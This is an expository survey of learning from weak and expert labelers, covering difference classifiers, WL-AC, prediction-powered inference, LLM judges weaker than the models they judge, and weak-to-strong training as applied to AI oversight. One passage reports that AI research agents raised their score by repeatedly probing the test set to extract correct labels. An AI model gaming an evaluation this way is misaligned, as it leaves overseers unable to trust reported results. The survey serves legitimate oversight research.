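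Ordinary training can easily produce a difference classifier that misses many differences. Suppose that 20% of images are blurred, and that 30% of the blurred ones show a lesion that the resident always overlooks. The difference classifier can tell blurred images from sharp ones but cannot recognize the lesion. If it flags every blurred image, it raises a false alarm on 14% of all images. If it flags none, it misses a difference on only 6%. Training that counts both mistakes equally will therefore produce a classifier that flags none, and a final classifier that can recognize the lesion will learn to call it healthy.

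*Missed differences* also cause trouble in practice. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a multimodal language model labels data, a critic model looks for likely errors, and people correct the suspicious items. If the critic were perfect, people would only need to check a share of items equal to the labeling model's error rate. With that budget, classifiers trained on the resulting labels did slightly worse than they should have on all six data sets, because the critic had missed some mislabeled items. Adding a 10% buffer to the budget nearly closed the gap on four data sets and reduced it considerably on the other two.

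### A cap on missed differences

Zhang and Chaudhuri's first fix is a hard limit on missed differences. Among the difference classifiers that stay below this limit, their algorithm picks the one that flags the fewest inputs. In the lesion example, the classifier would have to flag every blurred image. The physician would then label 20% of the images, most of them unnecessarily, but the resident's labels on the other 80% would be safe to use. The limit tightens as learning proceeds. While the algorithm is aiming for an excess error of ε, missed differences may affect at most ε/64 of the inputs, so the bias they cause shrinks with the target.

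Enforcing the cap takes many expert labels. If the class of possible difference classifiers has VC dimension d′, keeping missed differences down to around ε takes about d′/ε expert labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d′ = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 labels before the learner starts on the actual task.

The second repair needs fewer labels because it trains the difference classifier only inside the current disagreement region. The learner never asks for labels outside the region, so a missed difference there does no harm. Suppose the region holds a share φ = 0.1 of the inputs. Missing differences on 10% of the inputs inside the region then affects only 1% of all inputs. The classifier can therefore miss differences at a rate of ε/φ inside the region instead of ε, which takes about d′φ/ε labels, or 100 instead of 1,000. The permitted rate grows as the region shrinks,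 but it applies to fewer inputs, so the number of wrong labels stays within the same limit. This addresses the concern of a referee who reviewed Zhang and Chaudhuri's paper and worried that the rate would "blow up".

The region changes as the learner rules out candidates, so a difference classifier trained for one region may be too inaccurate for the next. The algorithm therefore works in stages, called epochs, and trains a new difference classifier in each.

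### One epoch from start to finish

The physician alone labels a small starting sample. Each epoch then halves the target for the excess error, so epoch k aims for ε_k = 1/2^k, and seven epochs bring it below 0.01. An epoch begins with the labeled data set that the previous one produced and goes through six steps:

1. *Find the disagreement region.* To test an image, the learner fits the best classifier to its data set, and then the best classifier that gives this image the opposite label. If the second fits worse by more than 1.5ε_k, all the remaining candidates agree about the image, and the learner infers its label. Otherwise the image is in the region. This test saves the learner from having to list all the candidates.
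2. *Measure the region.* The learner estimates the region's share of the data, φ, from unlabeled images.
3. *Train a difference classifier.* The learner draws random images from the region and asks both labelers about each one. From these pairs of labels it picks the difference classifier that flags the fewest images without breaking the cap.
4. *Label a new random sample.* Images outside the region get their inferred labels. Inside it, flagged images go to the physician and the rest to the resident.
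5. *Check the sample size.* The learner fits a classifier to the sample and calculates how far sampling error could have misled it. If the margin is too wide for ε_k, it draws a sample twice as large and repeats step 4. It cannot fix the size beforehand, because the number of images it needs depends on the best-in-class error ν, which it does not know.
6. *Pass the data set on.* The new sample, with labels from all three sources, is the starting point for the next epoch.

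Suppose the cut-offs are again 0.50 and 0.55, and the disagreement region runs from 0.40 to 0.60 in an epoch with ε_k = 1/64. The possible difference classifiers are intervals, so d′ = 2. Step 3 takes roughly d′φ/ε_k = 2 × 0.2 × 64, or about 26 expert labels. If the resulting classifier flags almost exactly the stretch from 0.50 to 0.55, then of 1,000 images in step 4, the learner infers the labels of 800, the resident labels 150 and the physician labels 50. Without the resident, the physician would have labeled 200.

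### The guarantees

The theorems rest on one assumption about the difference classifiers. Write DIS(r) for the disagreement region of all classifiers that differ from the best one, h*, on at most a share r of the inputs. *Assumption 1* is that for any r and η above zero, the class of difference classifiers contains some f with

Pr[f predicts no difference, the labelers differ, and x is in DIS(r)] ≤ η,

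Pr[f predicts a difference, and x is in DIS(r)] ≤ α(r, η).

The first line limits missed differences, and the second defines α as the share of inputs that f has to flag to meet that limit.

One of the paper's referees thought the assumption "very strong", while another thought it hardly restrictive at all. Both had a point, because the assumption is easy to satisfy if the aim is only a correct result, but saving labels takes a much better difference classifier. A classifier that flags everything never misses a difference, so the first line holds whenever the class includes it. But α is then the whole disagreement region, and the physician has to answer every question.

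The *consistency theorem* guarantees that, under Assumption 1, the final classifier's error against the physician's labels is at most ν + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner would have the same guarantee if the physician had answered all its questions.

The *label-complexity theorem* limits the number of expert labels. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is

A · d · (ν²/ε² + 1) + θ · d′ · (ν/ε + 1),

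where A is the largest value, over all r ≥ ε, of

[α(2ν + r, r/1024) + r] / (2ν + r).

The first term bounds the number of labels needed to learn the target classifier. It has the same form as the bound for disagreement-based learning with one labeler, dθ(1 + ν²/ε²), except that A replaces the disagreement coefficient θ. Both A and θ compare a share of the inputs with the distance between the remaining candidates and h*. That distance is at most 2ν + r, since h* has error ν and a candidate with excess error r has error ν + r. The share in θ includes every input in the disagreement region, while the share in A includes only those that are also flagged, plus a small allowance r. If the difference classifier flags little of the disagreement region, A is much smaller than θ.

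The second term is the number of labels needed to learn the difference classifier. A third referee suspected that this might be nearly as many as learning the target itself takes. That is true in the example with the two cut-offs, because the flagged stretch begins at 0.50, the physician's cut-off, so a learner that has located the stretch precisely has already learned the target. Zhang and Chaudhuri agree that, when labels have no noise and d′ is about as large as d, the two terms are of the same order. They advise using a simpler class of difference classifiers.

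When ν is above zero, the difference classifier needs relatively few labels, because the number it needs grows with 1/ε, while the number the target classifier needs grows with 1/ε². It takes fewer observations to confirm that something almost never happens than to measure how often it happens. If 300 checks turn up no missed difference, the learner can be 95% confident that the rate of missed differences is below 1%. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, with the same confidence, takes about 3,500 labels. Training the difference classifier only requires confirming that missed differences are rare, because under Assumption 1 some classifier in the class misses almost no differences.

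Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider a looser standard, which treats the resident's answer as correct on some questions and the physician's as correct on the rest. If the resident's answer is used for a randomly chosen quarter of questions, the learner needs roughly three quarters as many expert labels.

### Linear classifiers with 100 dimensions

The paper works out one case in which the saving is easy to calculate. The inputs are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, and the classifiers are linear boundaries through its center. Each difference classifier flags the inputs on which some pair of these linear classifiers disagree, which in two dimensions is a pair of opposite wedges. The weak labeler may be wrong only inside one such region, which holds a share g of the inputs. For this case θ is at most √d, d′ is at most 5d, and the bound (the paper's Corollary 1) becomes

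d · max(g/ν, 1) · (ν²/ε² + 1) + d^1.5 · (1 + ν/ε).

With the expert alone, the bound for disagreement-based learning is d^1.5 · (1 + ν²/ε²). The table compares the two for d = 100, ν = 0.1 and g = 0.2, again without constants and logarithms.

| Expert labels | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 101,000 | 10,001,000 |
| With weak labeler: learning the target | 20,200 | 2,000,200 |
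| With weak labeler: learning the differences | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| With weak labeler: total | 31,200 | 2,101,200 |
| Share spent on the differences | 35% | 5% |

The weak labeler reduces the bound by about 70% at the lower precision and nearly 80% at the higher one. At ε = 0.01, it would reduce the bound somewhat even if the learner had to flag as many as 89% of the inputs.

The constants could change this conclusion. Corollary 1 includes the factor of 5 in d′. Writing it separately raises the number of labels needed to learn the differences at ε = 0.01 from 11,000 to 55,000, and the total to 75,200. The constants in the algorithm are far larger. For a class of difference classifiers with d′ = 1, a region holding 10% of the data, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the rough count d′φ/ε gives 10 expert labels, while the algorithm's formula gives about 15 million. Zhang and Chaudhuri chose these constants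 to make the proof work, and the paper reports no experiments. Its results describe how the number of labels grows and can't be used to decide how many to buy.

The comparison in the table also favors the weak labeler. In this example, labeling random inputs takes about dν/ε² = 100,000 expert labels at ε = 0.01, so the expert-alone method in the first row does no better than random labeling. Hanneke's 2025 algorithm reduces the leading term to dν²/ε² = 10,000 without a weak labeler, which is less than the 31,200 in the table. Some of the savings that appear to come from the weak labeler would therefore also come from choosing questions better.

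A good enough weak labeler can still beat this figure. The last epoch uses most of the expert labels, and Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound for a single epoch is about d(ν + ε)(g + ε)/ε² labels to learn the target. If g is 0.02 instead of 0.2, this is about 212,000 at ε = 0.001. Learning the differences adds 101,000, for a total of 313,000, while the leading term for the best method with the expert alone is 1,000,000. The saving is possible because g is now smaller than ν. The physician departs from the best linear rule on 10% of inputs, and the resident differs from the physician on at most 2%, so the resident must share at least four fifths of the physician's exceptions to the rule. These exceptions are noise to a linear classifier, and a learner with only the physician needs more labels to compensate for all of them. The resident's labels already reflect most of them, so the learner needs fewer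 from the physician.

### When the expert has to answer nearly everything

A weak labeler can be right on most inputs and still save almost no expert labels. If the resident is unreliable only within 0.05 of the physician's cut-off, the difference classifier sends a quarter of the questions to the physician when the disagreement region runs from 0.30 to 0.70. Once the region has shrunk to 0.45 to 0.55, it sends all of them. Most of the labels are requested after that. With ν = 0.1 and seven epochs, disagreement-based learning uses about 70% of its labels in the last epoch and about 5% in the first four together. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to ordinary active learning once every question goes to the physician, which at least avoids training more difference classifiers.

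Where the weak labeler makes mistakes thus matters more than how many it makes. Savings continue if it agrees with the expert on a constant fraction of the inputs near the boundary. The resident with a cut-off of 0.55 meets this condition by being right about everything just below 0.50. Noise can also help in a limited sense, because it keeps the disagreement region from shrinking to nothing. The weak labeler then remains useful if it is reliable in enough of the region that remains.

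This method handles random mistakes worse than mistakes with a pattern. Suppose a resident presses the wrong key on a random 10% of images. At ε = 0.01, the difference classifier may miss differences on at most 0.01/64 of the inputs, or about 0.016%. Since one unflagged image in ten has a wrong label, the classifier can leave only about 0.16% of all images unflagged inside the disagreement region, and the physician has to label practically everything else in it. Yet this is the random classification noise of the previous section, which is the easiest kind to average out. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their algorithm performs poorly on random mistakes, since they designed it for a biased labeler.

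Chen also objects that the learner has to know a suitable class of difference classifiers in advance, and that in real systems there may be no simple class that contains a good one. A richer class is more likely to contain one, but its VC dimension d′ is higher, so searching it takes more expert labels. According to Chen, this requirement starts to dominate when d′ reaches about 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above that. Chen's own method doesn't use a difference classifier.

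The last case is a weak labeler who always gives the opposite of the expert's answer. Zhang and Chaudhuri write that no algorithm can then both be consistent and save labels. Their own algorithm cannot, because the difference classifier has to flag every input. But the general claim seems too strong when there are only two possible labels. A learner could ask both labelers about 300 random inputs, find that they differ on every one, and conclude with 95% confidence that they agree on less than 1% of inputs. It could then reverse all the other weak labels, which would add up to about one percentage point of error. Reversing labels does not work in general with the difference classifier, because the cap applies only to missed differences. A flagged input may be a false alarm, and reversing its label would then introduce a mistake.

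A weak labeler who is always wrong is more useful than one who is wrong half the time at random, because the random labeler's answers carry no information about the expert's.

### Predictable mistakes in AI oversight

One of Zhang and Chaudhuri's referees suggested thinking of the weak labeler as a classifier that already exists, perhaps from an older system or from a task with more plentiful labels. Such a classifier is useful if it is easy to "amend", meaning the learner can readily find out where it is wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri do not discuss AI oversight, but a small model or an automated test that judges a larger model's work fits this description. Learning when such a proxy fails is also the subtask that *Concrete Problems* described in 2016.

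For AI-written code, the weak labeler might be ordinary reviewers who regularly miss one kind of security hole, and the expert labeler might be a slow, expensive security audit. If the hole occurs only in a recognizable kind of program, such as one that opens files sent by strangers, a difference classifier can learn to send those programs to the auditors and leave the rest to the reviewers. If the reviewers' mistakes are scattered across all kinds of programs, nearly every program needs an audit, even if the reviewers' overall error rate is the same. The number of audits saved therefore depends on how well the learner can predict the reviewers' mistakes.

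Finding out whether the mistakes are predictable also takes audits. These must include programs that look harmless, because the learner needs to know whether the reviewers are right about those too. This is why step 3 of the algorithm sends random inputs from the disagreement region to both labelers. Suppose the auditors examine 300 randomly chosen programs that the difference classifier would have left to the reviewers, and find no holes. They can be 95% confident that the reviewers miss a hole in fewer than 1% of such programs. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 audits with no holes found. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that the first 300 audits will find nothing. With only 50 audits, a developer cannot rule out a rate of 5% with the same confidence, even if all 50 programs are sound.

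## Using expert labels to correct the weak labels

A learner can also use a weak labeler without predicting where the labeler makes mistakes. It gets weak labels for every item and expert labels for a random sample of the same items, then uses the differences between the two to correct its estimate of how often each classifier is wrong. Chen takes this approach, partly because the difference classifier works so poorly when the weak labeler's mistakes follow no pattern.

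### A loss that cancels the bias

Training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss, where the loss on an item is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let L be a classifier's loss on an item by the expert's label, and L′ its loss by the weak label. The learner always knows L′ but knows L only if the expert has labeled the item, which happens with a probability p that the learner sets. Chen's *shifted doubly robust loss* is

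L′ + (L − L′)/p if the expert labels the item, and L′ otherwise.

Its average over the random choice of whether to ask the expert is

p × [L′ + (L − L′)/p] + (1 − p) × L′ = L′ + (L − L′) = L.

The weak label drops out, so the estimate is right on average (*unbiased*) no matter how bad the weak labeler is. The loss is "doubly" robust because it is right if either p or all the weak labels are correct. When the weak labels are all correct, L − L′ is zero, so an error in p has no effect.

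Suppose the resident's cut-off is 0.55, the physician's is 0.50, and there are 1,000 images with evenly spread scores. With p = 0.2, the physician labels about 200 images, and each correction counts five times. The two labelers differ on the 50 images scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and the physician labels about ten of these.

| | Classifier with cut-off 0.50 | Classifier with cut-off 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
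| Errors by the resident's labels | 50 | 0 |
| Correction from ten physician labels | 10 × (−5) = −50 | 10 × 5 = +50 |
| Corrected errors | 0 | 50 |

The method corrects the average without changing individual labels, so the learner now chooses the right cut-off even though 40 of the 50 images still have the wrong label.

### When a weak labeler does more harm than good

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of items and the weak labeler on a share a. With two possible labels, L and L′ differ exactly when the weak label is wrong, so the variance of the corrected loss per item is

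e(1 − e) + a(1/p − 1).

The first term would remain even if the expert labeled every item, while the second comes from asking the expert about only some of them. Importance weighting without weak labels counts each expert label 1/p times and has variance e(1 − e) + e(1/p − 1). Using the weak labels replaces e, the classifier's error rate, with the weak labeler's error rate in the second term. The table uses e = 0.3 and p = 0.2, and its last column gives the 95% margin of error for the classifier's error rate.

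| Method | Variance per item | Margin with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, no weak labels | 0.21 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.41 | ±7.4 points |
| Corrected loss, weak labeler wrong on 10% | 0.21 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.61 | ±4.8 points |
| Corrected loss, weak labeler wrong on 50% | 0.21 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.21 | ±9.2 points |

The weak labeler helps only if it is wrong less often than the classifier, here on less than 30% of items. That threshold is a little too high if every item has the same chance of going to the expert, because the learner can then just average the 200 or so expert labels, for a variance of 0.21/0.2 = 1.05 per item. To beat that, the weak labeler has to be wrong on less than 21% of items.

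A weak labeler can also become harmful during training, because the classifier's error falls while the weak labeler's may not. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of items and the weak labeler on 50%, using the weak labels makes the variance about 40 times as large.

Comparing two classifiers is much safer, because weak-label mistakes cancel out wherever the two agree. Chen shows that a bad weak labeler can increase the variance of a comparison by at most a constant factor. Suppose two classifiers differ on 5% of items and p is again 0.2. The variance of the estimated difference in their error rates is about 0.25 without weak labels, 0.13 if the weak labeler is wrong on a tenth of the items where they differ, and 0.85 if it is wrong on all of them. But the learner also needs the error rate of a single classifier, which determines how much worse a candidate must look before the learner can safely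 discard it.

### WL-AC

Chen's algorithm, WL-AC (for "Weak Labeler Active Cover"), therefore keeps checking whether the weak labeler is worth using. It processes a stream of items in blocks, each with three phases:

1. *Test the weak labeler.* The learner compares expert and weak labels on random items from the current disagreement region. If mistakes inside the region affect a larger share of all items than the best classifier so far gets wrong, it stops using weak labels for this block. Otherwise, it sets p roughly in proportion to a cautious estimate of the weak labeler's error rate.
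2. *Collect labels.* The learner infers the labels of items outside the region, as before. Each item inside goes to the expert with probability p and otherwise keeps its weak label.
3. *Update.* The learner computes the corrected loss of the candidates and discards those that are clearly worse than the best one. The disagreement region shrinks, and the next block begins.

The test covers only the disagreement region, where the learner still needs labels. The test itself uses expert labels, and proving that a weak labeler is perfect would take infinitely many. WL-AC therefore doubles the size of the test only until it has used about as many expert labels as the training phase is expected to need. If the best classifier is so accurate that even a rough test would use more expert labels than it could save, the learner skips the test and trains without the weak labeler.

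Suppose the same algorithm would use N expert labels in a block without weak labels. Ignoring constants and the expert labels used by the test, WL-AC needs about N times the weak labeler's error rate in the region. For the resident who presses the wrong key on a random 10% of images, this means 100 expert labels instead of 1,000. But the proof multiplies the error rate by 32, so it guarantees a saving only if the weak labeler is wrong on less than about 3% of the region. Even with a malicious weak labeler, WL-AC never needs more than a constant times N.

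These savings depend on the weak labeler's mistakes being spread fairly evenly over the region. Chen measures the unevenness by κ, the highest error rate at any input in the region divided by the lowest. The test estimates only the average error rate, but p has to be high enough for the inputs where the weak labeler is worst, so WL-AC multiplies the estimated rate by κ. If the rate varies between 5% and 20%, κ is 4, and the learner may need four times as many expert labels as it would if the errors were even.

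The resident with the cut-off of 0.55 is always wrong in one stretch and always right elsewhere. This makes κ infinite, so the theory guarantees no saving, but a difference classifier handles this resident easily. The two methods suit opposite kinds of mistakes, and Chen suggests combining them as future work.

### Tests on corrupted digits

Chen tested a simplified WL-AC on MNIST-C, a collection of handwritten digits with 16 kinds of image corruption. The learner was a small neural network that had to read digits covered in speckles. A neural network's disagreement region is hard to compute, so this version uses the network's uncertainty to decide which images are in dispute. It also sets κ to 1 and uses 600 correctly labeled images for validation.

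The first weak labeler gave the right digit with a fixed probability and otherwise picked one of the other nine at random. When the labeler was wrong less than half the time, WL-AC clearly beat both random labeling and ordinary active learning, using up to 80% fewer expert labels. At an error rate of 50%, WL-AC lost the advantage it gained from choosing uncertain images. Chen suggests that this is the hardest case, because a more accurate labeler is useful and the algorithm quickly detects a less accurate one and stops using it.

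In a more realistic test, the weak labels came from networks trained on other kinds of images, such as clean or blurred digits. Their mistakes were probably not evenly spread, yet WL-AC needed about 40% as many expert labels as random labeling and 56% as many as active learning without weak labels. The assumption about κ may matter less in practice than in the proof, but the evidence for this is limited to one small network and one easy data set.

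### Measuring a model instead of training it

The same correction works when the goal is to measure a model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of real observations with many machine predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, with no assumptions about the quality of the predictions. To estimate how often a model's answers are acceptable, for example, a developer can have an LLM judge all of them and have people check a random few:

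estimate = judge's average on the unchecked answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the checked ones.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On another 200, people pass 74% and the judge passes 82%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. This is lower than the 74% from the human labels alone because the judge passed 82% of the checked answers but only 80% of the others, which suggests that the checked answers were slightly better. If the judge and the people disagree on 12% of the checked answers, the margin of error is ±4.7 points, compared with ±6.1 for the human labels alone. Reaching ±4.7 points with human labels alone would take about 330 of them.

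Later versions multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's scores, and at λ = 1 it is the formula above. Choosing λ is a gradual form of WL-AC's decision to keep or drop the weak labeler. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75, and the 200 labels then give the same precision as about 360 would without the judge.

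*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a simple rule for how many human labels are saved. When there are many more machine scores than human ones, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, and one of 0.7 saves about 49%. A judge whose scores are negatively correlated with the human ones can also save labels, because squaring removes the sign and λ can be negative.

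Gao and colleagues tested the method on six data sets of machine translations, estimating how much better one system is than another. With an LLM judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with 20 to 200 human labels, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human labels alone. Gao and colleagues warn that with very few human labels, the usual significance test can produce too many false positives, partly because it estimates λ and the variance from the same small sample.

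### Choosing which items people check

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) adds a way to choose which items people label. The method collects human labels mostly where the model is uncertain and, like Chen's loss, divides each correction by the probability that the item was chosen. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the machine label's expected squared error, so an item whose machine label has a 25% chance of being wrong should be five times as likely to go to a person as one with a 1% chance.

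Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied this to social science questions, such as whether hedging makes a request seem more polite. They asked GPT-4o to label each text and state its confidence, and trained a second model to predict GPT-4o's errors from that confidence. Depending on the question, 250 to 750 human labels gave the same precision as 1,000 without the LLM. A simpler method, which chose texts for human labeling at random and fixed λ at 1, did worse than human labels alone on both politeness questions.

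An LLM's labels can agree well with people's on individual items and still lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole dataset. Gligorić and colleagues found the highest agreement on news headlines about global warming, but an analysis based only on the LLM's labels for those headlines got the direction of the effect wrong, and none of its intervals contained the true value.

Active selection is risky if the uncertainty scores are poor. *Active Statistical Inference* relies on these scores, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) calls the approach "brittle" when the scores are noisy. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) compared a newer adaptive method with simpler ones on eight data sets and found that the extra adaptivity sometimes reduced precision.

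Confident mistakes cause the most trouble. Suppose an automated reviewer checks 10,000 programs and confidently approves 100 that have a security hole. Because the reviewer is confident, each of the 100 has a 1% chance of being audited by an expert. There is a 37% chance that the auditors see none of them, in which case the estimate misses the problem. If they see one, it counts as 100 and the estimate is exactly right, but if they see two, the estimate is double the truth. The estimate is unbiased, but a developer who runs the procedure once can't rely on it. Sending a random 5% of all programs to the auditors would reduce the chance of missing all 100 to 0.6%.

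### Judges weaker than the model they judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ask in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how many expert labels such corrections can save when the model under evaluation may be better than its judge, the case that concerns alignment researchers. Without correction, the judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models get all of those right, plus some others. The model that is right on 90% overall agrees with the judge on 94% of questions, while the one that is right on 95% agrees on only 89%. The better model gets the lower score because it repeats fewer of the judge's mistakes.

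Correction removes this bias, but it saves a limited number of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the correct scores no more often than the model it judges is right, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The proof assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong and that the expert labels a random sample of items.

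For example, if a model fails on 10% of questions and a judge flags all of these failures plus an equal number of correct answers, the judge is right 90% of the time. But half of the failures it reports are false alarms, and using it reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most 44%. A judge that passed a random 90% of answers would be right 82% of the time and would not reduce that number at all.

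In tests with 2024 models on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, even the best possible method would nearly always have reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than half, and often by far less. The reduction was larger mainly when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit is also looser when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, each expert label can be as useful as up to four without the judge.

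## How a strong student can outperform its weak teacher

The methods in the last two sections all use some labels from an expert. In weak-to-strong training, the strong student gets only the weak teacher's labels, yet it is usually more accurate than the teacher. Experiments have measured this gain, and several theories explain it.

### How much of the gap students recover

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The models had to answer 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which chatbot answer people preferred, a task called reward modeling. Reward modeling is the closest of these to alignment practice, because developers train chatbots to give answers that a reward model scores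 highly.

On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, and PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers. In reward modeling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

A different method helped with each kind of task. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the weak label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, although it made small students slightly worse. For chess, they trained a chain of models, each learning from the labels of the next smaller one. For reward modeling, they first trained the student on the text of the chat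 conversations without the human ratings, which improved PGR by about 10–20%.

One test supports the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. The researchers trained a linear classifier on correct labels to read the answer from the student's internal activations. It was right 72% of the time on the original pretrained model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a similar effect in two-layer networks, where training on weak labels strengthens features from pretraining.

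The language results may be too optimistic, because the students had probably seen similar questions during pretraining. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach models that had learned from unlabeled images. PGR was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had achieved a much higher figure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, inventing and testing training methods and sharing the results. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

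| Task | Teacher and student | Method | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Smallest model, GPT-4 | Weak labels only | About 0.25 |
| Language questions | Smallest model, GPT-4 | Confidence loss | Nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Similar in size | Weak labels only | Up to 0.4 or more |
| Reward modeling | Various sizes | Weak labels only | About 0.1 |
| Image recognition | AlexNet, self-supervised models | Weak labels only | 0.4–0.6 |
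| Chat preferences | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 4B | Best human-tuned method | 0.23 |
| Chat preferences | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 4B | Best method from AI agents | 0.97 |

Several of the agents' methods estimate which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, calculates how likely each weak label is to be wrong from the teacher's confidence and whether the label matches the pretrained student's prediction. This serves the same purpose as a difference classifier, but uses the student's predictions because there are no expert labels to compare with. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representation, judged partly by whether similar examples have the same label.

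The figure of 0.97 warrants caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the test set guided their search. Some extracted correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up, starting with the examples they were least sure about. In effect, they were doing active learning with the scoring system as the expert labeler. However, the best method also worked on new math and coding data, while a second method worked only on the math data.

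The other reservation is about scale. Wen and colleagues tried the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the large model's own opinions poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. PGR has come close to 1 on one data set with small models, but not yet with the kind of model that developers deploy.

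### Errors the student cannot represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that a student can improve on its teacher simply because it cannot reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. The theorem covers tasks with numerical answers. The student's representation of the inputs is fixed after pretraining, and training on weak labels changes only what the student computes from that representation. A model's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

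The theorem has three conditions:

- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. This is true if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The set contains the correct function.
- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the teacher's labels over the whole distribution of inputs.

Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

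There is no condition on the teacher, whose mistakes can follow any pattern.

Suppose a medical resident rates the severity of a condition on a numerical scale. The resident's ratings have a constant bias of +0.3, plus a further bias of +0.4 for images from one scanner and −0.4 for images from another. Each scanner produces half the images, so the ratings are off by +0.7 or −0.1, and the resident's mean squared error is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25. The student predicts severity from the size and shape of the lesion, plus a constant. It can reproduce the bias of +0.3 by raising the constant, but it cannot tell which scanner an image came from, so it can only average over the two scanners. Its ratings are therefore 0.3 too high for every image, which gives an error of 0.09. The misfit is 0.4² = 0.16, which equals the difference between the two errors.

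The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The student is the point in its set closest to the teacher. Teacher, student and target form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less than 90°, a small step from the student toward the target would lead to a point closer to the teacher. Because the set is convex, that point would also be in the set, so the student would not have been the closest. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and the squared distance from teacher to target is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. When the set is a linear subspace, as in the example, the angle is exactly 90° and Pythagoras's theorem gives 0.5² = 0.3² + 0.4².

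In the linear case, Li and Cai give an exact formula for the gain, which also covers students that cannot represent the correct function:

gain = the part of the teacher's squared error that the student cannot represent − A,

where A is the error the student would have had with correct labels. In the example A is zero. If it were 0.20, the student's error would be 0.29, and it would do worse than its teacher.

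The teacher's overall accuracy therefore does not determine the student's accuracy. If the resident's ratings were 0.4 too high for everyone and off by 0.3 depending on the scanner, the resident's error would still be 0.25, but the student's would be 0.16 instead of 0.09. If the student could also tell the scanners apart, it would copy both mistakes and do no better than the resident.

In active learning, a class of classifiers that fits the labels badly needs more of them, but in weak-to-strong training a bad fit to the weak labels produces the student's gain, as long as the class fits the correct labels well. This gain does not depend on the choice of questions. More ratings from the same resident would leave the student's error at 0.09.

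### The misfit theorem in practice

In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They also trained a large pretrained chemistry model on labels from each of eight much smaller ones, producing eight students that predicted properties such as how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They ranked the students by the teacher's error minus the misfit, which the theorem gives as an upper limit on the student's error. On the fat-solubility data, the student with the lowest limit also had the lowest error. But its error was 1.07, above the limit of 0.90, so the conditions of the theorem did not quite hold.

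A second version of the theorem covers a student that can only get within ε of the correct function, which raises the limit by an amount on the order of √ε. For ε = 0.01 that is about 0.1, which would cancel more than half of the gain in the medical example. Training on a finite sample adds another term, which shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

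A large misfit doesn't prove that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had a model with a good representation teach one with a poor representation, the misfit was about equal to the accuracy the student lost. They also found that a larger network is not always stronger. With little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned a worse representation than a two-layer network and behaved like the weaker model.

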